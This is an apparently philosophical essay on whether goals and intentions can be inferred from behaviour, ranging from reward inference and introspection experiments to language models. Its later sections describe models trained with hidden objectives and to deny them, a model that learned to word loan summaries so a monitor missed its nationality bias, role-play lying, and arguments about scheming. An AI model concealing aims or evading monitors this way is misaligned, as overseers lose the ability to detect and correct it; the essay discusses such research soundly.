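On the first reading, he wants to smoke and also wants to *tell* his doctor that he would like to quit. Nobody who knew him would accept any of the three readings. A more sensible reading is that he wants to quit but gives in to temptation. Suppose the pleasure of a cigarette has a value of 4 to him, the later harm to his health has a value of −6, and he halves the value of anything in the future. When a friend offers him a cigarette, the pleasure is immediate but the harm is in the future, so smoking is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and he accepts. When he thinks about next month's cigarettes, both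 are in the future, so smoking is worth 2 − 3 = −1 and he tells his doctor that he wants to stop.

More observation would not help us choose between the four readings, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the man's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. They contrast this problem with two milder ones. Not knowing the scale of the scores is harmless, as it is for utility functions. And if we knew that someone always chose the best action, watching him in enough different environments would remove most of the remaining doubt. Neither point helps when we don't know how rational he is.

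### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Choosing the simplest pair does not rule out the three odd readings, because they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, as Solomonoff's prior does. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's entire policy has a million binary digits. Each reading in the table needs only that program and a few more instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does". No pair can be much shorter than that program, because a pair needs only one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy.

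This assumes a programming language in which ordinary operations are short, since someone could design a language that gave the sensible reading a one-digit name. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result for the man who wants nothing, or for the other two readings in the table as long as the planner can read the program that computes the rewards.

The claim that the sensible reading is more complicated than the odd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much a sensible reading must include. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible reading would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The odd readings contain no such detail, because in each of them the man either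 never falls short of what he wants or always does. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have searched for a very long time for a simple way to infer goals and biases from behaviour and haven't found one, though they grant that this is not a proof.

A further result does not depend on the conjecture. Let −*R* be the reward function with the sign of every score changed, and let −*p* be the planner that changes the signs of any reward function before applying *p* to it. Then

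(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

If the sensible pair of goals and planning method fits the smoker's behavior, so does a reversed pair in which he dislikes the pleasure of smoking, wants to ruin his health, and plans against his own goals, because reversing both the goals and the planning leaves the behavior unchanged. The reversed pair takes only slightly longer to describe, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

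That conclusion is slightly too strong. If changing the signs takes 20 extra binary digits, Solomonoff's prior makes the reversed pair 2²⁰, or about a million, times less probable. The bigger problem is that the sensible pair may not be the shorter one. Suppose a chess player nearly always wins. We can say that he picks the move with the highest expected score, where a win scores 1 and a loss 0. We can also say that he picks the move with the lowest expected score, where a loss scores 1 and a win 0. The two descriptions are equally long, but in the second he wants to lose and is very bad at it.

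Armstrong and Mindermann consider machines that infer people's goals from their behaviour and then try to serve those goals. Inferring the reverse of someone's goal would be disastrous. They measure the damage by *regret*, the value of the best thing the machine could have done for the person minus the value of what it did. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved that whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

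Suppose the machine must either give the smoker a cigarette or withhold it, and that each option is worth between −1 and 1 to him. If it gives him one when that is worth −1 and withholding is worth 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it always withholds, its regret is also 2 when the man has the opposite preference. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, half the maximum. It can't guarantee anything better, because its regrets under *R* and −*R* always add up to the difference between the best and worst results, here 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. This is a worst case that a machine with no information about the planner cannot rule out, not an estimate of how likely the bad cases are.

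### A goal for every behaviour

We can also explain a person's strange behaviour by their beliefs rather than by a flawed planner. McGregor and colleagues treat the system as ideally rational and ask which combinations of a goal and a *believed* environment would make its behaviour optimal. In their framework, the goal is for some event, called success, to happen at least once, and the system maximises the probability of this. They prove that every deterministic behaviour (one that involves no chance) is the only optimal behaviour for some such combination.

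The proof uses a trivial construction, an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently rules out success. The smoker might believe that a spirit will admit him to heaven only if he follows a certain script for the rest of his life, and that the script tells him to accept every cigarette and complain about it to his doctor. A stone could be assigned the belief that it will succeed only by lying still. The one exception is random behaviour. If tossing a coin to choose between two actions were optimal, always taking the first would be just as good, so tossing the coin could not be the *only* best policy.

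Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly as it learns would not exclude such attributions, at least when the system's memory has no limits. For such systems, McGregor and colleagues also prove that if a behaviour is optimal for some believed environment, the later behaviour is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The smoker's belief in the script meets this requirement, because at each step the rest of the script still sets out what he should do.

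Oddly, the system must assume when updating that it has not yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and is now in a situation where action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it has failed so far and needs action B to succeed. It should choose B, because a second success adds nothing.

McGregor and colleagues call their theorem, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They admit that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and they doubt that a belief like the smoker's would often be a useful explanation. Lewis's principle of charity would rule out attributing that belief to the smoker, since nothing in the man's life has given him a reason to believe in the spirit. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in the limits of real minds,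 which they have only begun to study.

### Measuring how far behaviour is directed at a goal

A less ambitious question is how much a given goal helps us predict what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure this with a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They first choose which of the system's decisions to consider and which outcomes the goal is about. Then, for each level of success the system could reach, they model it as behaving as randomly as possible while still reaching that level, so as to assume as little as possible. The score is how accurately the best of these models predicts the system's actual behaviour, minus the accuracy of a random guess.

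Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model also gives this move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

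A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because running away is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. That would match our intuitions but rule out, by assumption, a mouse that wants the cheese and consistently plans in ways that keep it from getting any.

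The score depends heavily on which outcomes the goal may be about. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score, because some goal rewards exactly what it does, as the smoker's script did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only a system's effects, but other ambiguities remain. In one experiment, an agent crossed a 4 × 10 grid beside a cliff to reach any square in a goal region. When they enlarged the region, the agent's score for its actual goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have achieved it. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest squares in the region, as it would if its goal were to reach only those. Choosing the highest-scoring goal would therefore have meant attributing a narrower goal to the agent than its real one.

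They also prove that if a decision can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the score for the intermediate step is at least as high as the score for the outcome. Suppose the colleague's praise can help her get the post only by winning your vote. Her praise then scores at least as high for winning your vote as for getting the post, so we can't tell from the score which she wants for its own sake.

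Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze without cheese. Since no route leads to cheese, all routes are equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. They object that any agent would then count as directed at anything outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is 0 for any goal the system cannot affect, so it does not have this consequence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in such a maze, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed.

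It is still true, though a smaller point, that a hungry mouse searching the empty maze and a well-fed mouse strolling through it both score 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept this when they write that their score measures evidence, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. In this case there is still a fact about which mouse is looking for food, and somebody could find it out by putting cheese in the maze and seeing which mouse runs to it.

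The problem of how finely to specify a goal is harder. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or only to secure it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can make any goal more specific by adding another condition, and they see no general way to tell which version a system has. We can test many of these conditions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal. They also ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the mouse. That seems easy to answer, because a mouse that owned cheese it couldn't reach would keep looking. But as with Quine's rabbit, nothing the mouse could do, and probably nothing in its brain, would show whether it wants the cheese or all the undetached parts of the cheese. If there is no fact about this, it hardly matters, because the mouse would act the same way with either goal.

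Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. But once someone has chosen the outcomes, the score is as much a fact about the mouse's behaviour as a road's length in miles is a fact about the road. The score's dependence on that choice is still a bigger problem than a choice of units, because we can convert miles to kilometres, but no formula converts a score for wanting cheese into a score for wanting warmth.

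### The parallel with physics

Critics of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument reply that it would also undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, much as we explain the smoker by a planner and a reward function. Odd pairs of laws and initial conditions fit the history too. In one, the law produces this history whatever the initial conditions are, like the planner that ignores all goals. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole history and the law only reproduces it. If such pairs were always among the simplest, a preference for simplicity could not lead us to the real laws. Many people think that such a preference can lead us to them, at least in principle, so the critics suspect a mistake in the argument about goals.

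The parallel shows the weakest step in that argument. The shortest program for the history of the universe presumably works by applying the real laws to the real initial conditions. The odd pairs are short only because they contain that program, so they are slightly longer than the real pair. Similarly, the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour might work by weighing the pleasure of smoking against his health and discounting the future. The odd readings would then contain the sensible reading, which would be the simplest. The detail about chocolate and wine does not rule this out, because a planner can be very complicated and still be part of the shortest program for equally complicated behaviour.

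The cases also differ because physicists want to know what would happen in experiments that nobody performs, and the odd laws make absurd predictions about those experiments. The smoker's policy already includes what he would do in every situation, so all the pairs that fit it make the same predictions. A physicist who knew the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out, but someone who knew the smoker's whole policy would still have to decide what the smoker wants. Quine gave Chomsky much the same answer about translation.

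Changing the signs also has a counterpart in physics. Physicists could reverse the sign of every charge, making the electron positive and the proton negative, without changing any prediction. The choice of sign is a convention, so nobody asks which sign the electron *truly* has. Perhaps "he wants to ruin his health and plans perversely" is likewise an odd way of saying that he wants to quit. That would be harmless until someone acted on it, because a machine that took −*R* as a guide to what is good for the smoker would push cigarettes on him.

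### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what goals people are likely to have and what counts as approximately rational. We cannot get them from observation alone. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

Whether such an assumption gives us a fact or a convention depends on what it excludes. The assumption that people do not plan perversely is arguably part of what "wanting" means. Wanting something involves at least being disposed to try for it, so a chess player who avoids losing in every circumstance does not want to lose. On this view, saying that he wants to lose but plans perversely misuses the word "wants", and it is a fact about him that he wants to win.

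Finer judgements look more like conventions. We call it a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a social security number, since we assume nobody cares about the number. It is less clear whether the smoker who counts his future health at half its value is making a mistake or simply cares less about the future. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people answer such questions differently. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two standards of rationality are equally reasonable, and no physical fact favours either, adopting one of them makes people agree without showing that they are right.

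### Looking inside

The theorem about planners concerns behaviour, so evidence about the mechanism could exclude pairs that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and in this situation the two goals are exact opposites. If she wants the money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win, but if she wants to seduce Bob, she has judged from his manner that she will probably lose.

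Now suppose we can read the program Alice follows. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. The first clearly belongs to someone who wants money, and the second to someone who wants Bob.

The example shows slightly less than it seems to, because the two programs would act differently on other evenings, such as ones when Bob looked nervous. But the point extends to systems that always act alike. A device that looks up each action in a stored list differs physically from one that weighs pleasure against health, even if they always behave the same way. For an inner-state realist, this difference means there is still a fact about which goal each device has.

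We would still have to know what the inner states represent. Armstrong and Mindermann note that reading Alice's program helps only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it, and neurons have no labels. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems can produce the same goal in different ways, and that a goal may depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse can learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow.

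Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded, but they concede that the programs may be at fault. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of having a goal. The brain scans did distinguish adding from subtracting, but they recorded activity during the task, which seems a better place to look than a network's weights.

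Research on real mice suggests a deeper difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracked a mouse's *progress* through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. If so, a full account of the mechanism could explain exactly how the mouse gets to the cheese without containing any part that corresponds to a reward function.

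### Realistic planners and shared conclusions

No brain has unlimited memory or time, and psychologists can measure some of these limits directly. We can therefore use physical facts to rule out planners that nobody could carry out, but how much this narrows down a person's goal depends on which planners remain. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with someone who is still learning how best to get what they want. If we assume only that their average loss compared with the best choices shrinks towards zero, we can infer which action they prefer in each situation but not how they rank the others. A stronger assumption is that they stray from the best action at random, but less often when they would lose more by it, like the dots in the maze experiments. Under that assumption, the error in our estimate of their reward function has a guaranteed limit. But the assumption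 requires them to know the value of every action perfectly, which real people don't.

Even if we know what kind of planner a system is, we may not be able to tell which goal it has. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that discount the future as people seem to, steeply at first and then more gently. They find that several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, and that the behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the best policy for the agent.

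In such cases we can assert only what all the good hypotheses share. Suppose we know that the smoker counts the future at half its value, but not how much he cares about pleasure or health. He accepts a cigarette today, so the pleasure must be worth more than half the harm. He wants to stop next month, so the pleasure must be worth less than the whole harm. If the pleasure is worth 4, the harm is between 4 and 8. Every hypothesis in this range implies that he minds the harm more than he values the pleasure, so we can assert that without choosing a figure.

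The hypotheses differ on whether the smoker would benefit from a cigarette that did 30% less harm. If the harm of an ordinary cigarette is 5, the harm of the new one is 3.5, which is less than the pleasure he gets from it, but if the harm is 7, the new one's is 4.9, which is more. We might settle this by asking which cigarettes he would order for next month. If two figures led to the same predictions about everything he would ever do and fitted his brain equally well, there would be no fact about which was correct, and nothing to know beyond what they had in common.

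This approach needs a limit on which planners are allowed. Without one, every reward function fits the smoker's behavior, and the hypotheses share no conclusion about what he wants. If the limit comes from measured facts about his brain, the shared conclusions are facts about him. If it comes from a contested standard of rationality, they hold only for people who accept that standard, unless the rival standards happen to lead to the same conclusions. In the smoker's case, they partly do. Someone who thinks it irrational to discount the future so steeply and someone who considers it a matter of taste can both accept that he would rather not smoke next month, but they will disagree about whether he is making a mistake when he takes the cigarette tonight.

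## Concealed and mistaken intentions in people and language models

A poker player who bets confidently on a worthless hand hides her true intention from the other players, who can see her bet and hear her voice but can't tell from either that she is bluffing. Liars and flatterers hide their intentions in much the same way. An intention hidden from other people could still be known to someone who knew every physical fact. It would conflict with physicalism only if it were hidden from that person too.

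### What a bluff hides

In poker, a player wins the pot without showing her cards if all her opponents fold, or give up. A bluffer bets on a weak hand to make them fold. Suppose a third of large bets are bluffs, and the rest come from players who think they have the best hand. A skilled player makes her bluffs look exactly like her honest bets, so her tone, expression and bet size are equally likely whether or not she is bluffing. The probability that she is bluffing therefore stays at 1/3 however closely her opponents watch her.

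A spectator behind her chair can see that her cards are bad. Suppose a bluffer has cards this bad half the time, while someone who thinks she has the best hand has them only 1% of the time, when she has misread them. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167 for a bluff and 2/3 × 0.01 = 0.007 for an honest bet. The probability of a bluff is now 0.167 ÷ 0.174, or about 0.96.

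Anyone who treats intentions as hypotheses can answer the everyday objection by saying that a concealed intention is the one that best explains the wider data, even though the data on display do not favour it. The wider data include what the player does later, what she does when she thinks nobody is watching, and the state of her brain.

They also include what she would have done in other circumstances, which helps resolve the remaining doubt about whether she misread her cards. A bluffer hopes her opponents will fold, so she would not bluff against someone who never folds, but a player who wrongly thinks she has a flush would be glad if an opponent stayed in. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses the poker player as an example of deception in the full sense. She bets *because of* the effect on her opponent's beliefs, and she would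 act differently if she expected a different reaction.

The bluffer, however, conceals what she believes about her cards and how she plans to win, not her goal. Everyone knows that she wants the pot, and an honest bettor wants it too. Oesterheld's formula assigns utility functions to physical structures, so it could assign both players the same goal and leave out the difference in beliefs and plans that matters to the other players.

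The colleague who gives compliments may be hiding a goal as well as a plan. Her compliments fit either motive, but other things she has said or done might help us distinguish them. For example, she may have praised a talk she slept through, or told her sister that she still needed two votes.

A more careful flatterer would leave less evidence. She might keep praising you for a year after the vote and compliment a few people without votes to hide her motive. Almost everything anyone observed would then fit encouragement better than flattery. But keeping up the pretence takes some planning, so she would still differ physically from a sincere admirer in whatever does the planning. She would also act differently if she were sure that nobody could ever find out. If she matched the sincere admirer in all these respects, it would be hard to say what made her praise a pretence.

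### A player who dies before she bets

Suppose the player decides to bluff if the next card is a spade, but dies of a heart attack before the dealer turns it over. She told nobody about her plan, and it doesn't explain anything she did. Yet she seems to have intended to bluff.

An inner-state realist can say that a person's decision was a state of her brain, which someone with good enough instruments could have found at the time. Once her brain has decayed, nobody may ever know what she decided, but on this view the question still has a definite answer, just as there is a definite answer to what a particular Roman soldier ate on a particular morning.

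An interpretationist has to rely on what she would have done. Whether she would have bet when a spade appeared isn't enough to settle whether she intended to bluff, because she might have seen her opponent smile, lost her nerve and folded, and she would still have intended to bluff until then. The interpretation therefore has to draw on many conditionals, such as that she would have looked for a spade as the card turned, already had a sum in mind, and whispered her plan to a trusted friend who asked. A few of these can be false if enough of the others are true. Lewis's all-knowing investigator could use them, as he could for the walker who glimpsed a rabbit and forgot it.

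If she had only toyed with the idea, there might be no answer to whether she had decided. A complete description of her brain might show a leaning towards the bluff, some hesitation, and nothing that clearly counted as a decision. Her death would not be the cause of this indeterminacy.

Oesterheld's method treats the whole structure as data, so a bluffing card player's brain would be part of the evidence even if she never moved again. For her intention to be a hidden fact beyond the physical ones, there would have to be two physically identical players, only one of whom intends to bluff. Ordinary concealment gives us no reason to believe in such a pair, because we always discover a bluff from a physical difference, such as the player's cards.

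### Whether people know their own reasons

If the player had lived, we could have asked her. Even a sincere answer might have been wrong, though many people would accept it as final if they were sure she was sincere. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that sincere people are often wrong about what influenced them.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

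In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to bring particular answers to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

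Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. A more important limit is that they measured averages. The stocking experiment shows that position influenced many choices, but it can't show which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order.

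*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists are wrong to conclude from the stockings that introspection is untrustworthy, because they confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and liked the last one best, without knowing that its place in the row made her like it. She would still be right that she meant to pick the best pair, even though she was wrong about a cause of her preference. Similarly, the colleague may not know that your tie reminds her of a generous uncle, but this would not make her wrong about wanting your vote.

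In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) could check individual answers. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, and on some trials the participant explained the choice while looking at the photograph. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face instead.

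Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the detection rate was at most 26%. They missed switches between dissimilar faces as often as switches between similar ones. When they missed a switch, they explained the choice they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real choices.

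Some of the participants' reasons could only have come from the photograph they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair as the reason for choosing a woman who was blonde. But others could only have come from the original choice. One participant liked a woman "because she smiled" while holding a picture of someone solemn. So the participants had not simply lost their original reasons. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form specific and detailed intentions, but warn against assuming that they do so for every ordinary decision.

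They also suggest that people may invent their reasons even when nobody has switched the photographs, because the two sets of explanations were so alike. The similarity alone does not show this. People can describe false memories as vividly as true ones, but that doesn't mean all their memories are false. The switch does show that confidence and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is right.

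A more dramatic case comes from "split-brain" patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In an experiment described in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, researchers showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech and the right hand, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. When he had to point to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, but according to *Creative brains*, he didn't say that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel; he explained that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken coop.

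Patients don't always produce such a story. *Split-Brain* describes a patient called Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after his right hemisphere saw the word "Texas". His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. The hemispheres may also be less separate than these cases suggest. *Visual integration across fixation* reports growing evidence that such patients can detect things anywhere in their field of vision and respond to them in speech or with either hand. But the patient with the shovel gave a false reason and seems to have believed it.

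In all these experiments, the participants were sincere, so even an honest answer from the colleague would not settle what her motive was.

### Hidden depths

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, drew a more radical conclusion in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argued that we have no stock of hidden beliefs and motives behind what we say and do, because the brain improvises them as we need them. On his view, when the colleague explains her compliment, she would be making up a motive on the spot, with no truer one behind it.

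A critic can answer that the experiments count against this view as much as for it. We know the split-brain patient was wrong about why he chose the shovel only because we know the real cause, that his right hemisphere, which controls his left hand, had seen snow. The students were wrong about why they named "Tide" because the word pairs had influenced many of them. If there were never facts about why people act, no explanation could be mistaken. The experiments show that people can invent reasons, but in most of the experiments there was a real cause that people failed to mention.

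People can also be right about their reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked American adults to make 100 choices between two homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers used only the choices to calculate the best-fitting weights. The correlation between the reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It averaged 0.57 when participants chose between films instead of homes.

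About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing *how* they combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The experimenters had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they made their choices, which people seldom do when they praise a talk.

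Morris and colleagues tested whether the participants had special insight into their weights or had simply worked them out from their choices, as anyone else could. They showed each set of choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. These observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the participants knew something their choices did not reveal. The correlation for homes surprised the experts. The 147 decision scientists who predicted it gave an average of 0.44, and only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80.

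The researchers treated the weights that best explained 100 choices as the true ones, without examining anyone's brain, and checked the self-reports against them. This applies the hypothesis view, and it is a strong reply to Chater, because there would be no reason for purely improvised motives to fit 100 choices so well or to match what the person said afterwards. He could still be right about other cases. Someone who chooses among identical pairs of stockings may have no reason beyond a vague liking, and then any more specific reason she gives is invented.

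### Planted objectives

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It consists of a network of numerical weights, which developers set by training it on a vast amount of text and then on examples of the behaviour they want. The model can describe its own aims in fluent English, but it may be mistaken about them, as people can be about theirs, or it may describe them falsely for a purpose.

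To test methods of finding a concealed aim, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and had teams look for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing the regulation of AI, or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked directly.

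The researchers then built an automatic investigator with tools for questioning and examining the models. The most effective tools had other language models write many different prompts for the model under investigation. This is a sensible way to look for a concealed aim because it collects evidence beyond what the model displays in ordinary conversation. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The behaviour was easier to find in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and further training against confessing made it even harder to find.

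Here the investigators could check their conclusions against a known answer, which nobody can do for the colleague or an ordinary model. The psychologists who studied lies about a toy car could do the same, because they had told some participants that they would not be building it. But the known answer is only the goal that the researchers tried to train into the model. The model may not have adopted that goal, since training can fail or can produce only a habit that resembles it.

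Smith and colleagues point out that we cannot assume a model believes what its training was meant to make it believe. They cite an experiment by Stewart Slocum and colleagues in which training on invented documents sometimes failed to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Researchers therefore have to check for the belief as they would in any other model. If they then train the model to hide the belief, its answers can no longer confirm it, but researchers can still look for indirect effects. For example, a model that believes a user is a woman may give her different advice, even if it never mentions her sex.

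### Why it is hard to label a lie

Several research groups have tried to build deception detectors, which would warn people when an AI system is deliberately misleading them. To test one, they need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that we do not yet have such examples, because labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

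They compare models with animals, which can mislead others in several ways. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not anyone is watching. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog might whine at the door, making its owner believe that it needs the toilet, and then play in the garden. It may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't acting on any view of what the owner believes.

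The same question arises for models. In an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications, and another copy of it made decisions based on the summaries. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may have acquired a reflex for describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues would expect a reflex in such a narrow task, but they say this needs further investigation. Researchers can investigate by changing the prompt and observing what the model does, which is far easier than changing the colleague's circumstances.

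Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model intends to deceive. A test of honesty called MASK gives a model a part to play and some facts, and then someone in the story asks about them. In one case, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a suspected breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but also described the agent's stiff posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. But the model may not have been trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who tells a lie on stage is not trying to fool the audience.

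Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. The larger and newer models mostly judged the MASK prompts implausible, and far less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers. These questions may have suggested to the models that the prompts were a test, so the answers do not show how the models interpreted the prompts before being asked.

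A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it claimed to be Qwen. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim without strong evidence against it, whereas it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told that it could stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, in which case it was sincerely mistaken rather than lying.

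The familiar problem behind these puzzles is that we can infer what someone believes from what she does only if we know what she wants. We can usually assume that animals want food, safety or a mate. Nobody knows which basic wants, if any, to attribute to a language model, so we have to guess its beliefs and desires together. The best evidence that someone is lying is often that her actions contradict her words. A model that only converses has no actions apart from its words, so when it contradicts itself, we can't tell from its conduct which statement it believes. Models that write programs or operate other software give us more behavior to compare with their statements.

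Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, labeling it "deceptive" is usually correct. But researchers who relied only on such cases could not tell whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deception that the model has written down, and later models may not write it down. Smith and colleagues therefore regard written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence.

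Some of these difficulties come from gaps in the evidence that better experiments could fill. In other cases, there may be no definite answer. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett's account of belief and accept that there may be no "ground truth" about exactly which belief a model has. In their example, you tell a friend that you left your keycard at home. You certainly believe that it is not with you, but there may be no answer to whether you believe you left it in the bedroom, in your coat pocket or just on some flat surface.

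They also point out that a pattern of deception need not have a single inner cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though no part of the program represents discovered attacks. It searches through possible moves each turn, and discovered attacks are often the best ones it finds. An opponent could use the pattern to predict its play, but someone who searched the program for the part responsible would find nothing. If a model's deception were like this, an interpretationist could still call it deception, but a detector that looked for a distinctive inner state would miss it.

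### Goals and behaviour in a neural network

Some researchers fear that a future AI system will behave well during training only to protect a goal of its own, and then pursue that goal once it can no longer be stopped. They call this scheming. One argument for expecting it is that far more possible goals would give a system a reason to fake good behaviour than would make it behave well sincerely, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

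Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Nearly all the rules that give the right answers to a set of addition problems used in training give wrong answers to new problems, yet trained networks usually get new problems right. Counting would work only if training were equally likely to produce each possibility. Critics answered that a careful version of the argument gives more weight to simpler goals.

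One possible defence of the counting argument is that counting is legitimate for goals because they come first and behaviour follows from them. Belrose and Pope call this view of goals "goal realism". On that view, a system has a slot that holds its goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They prefer "goal reductionism", according to which a network learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise these habits as a goal. If they are right, there is no true underlying goal. Belrose later explained that the section on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of counting.

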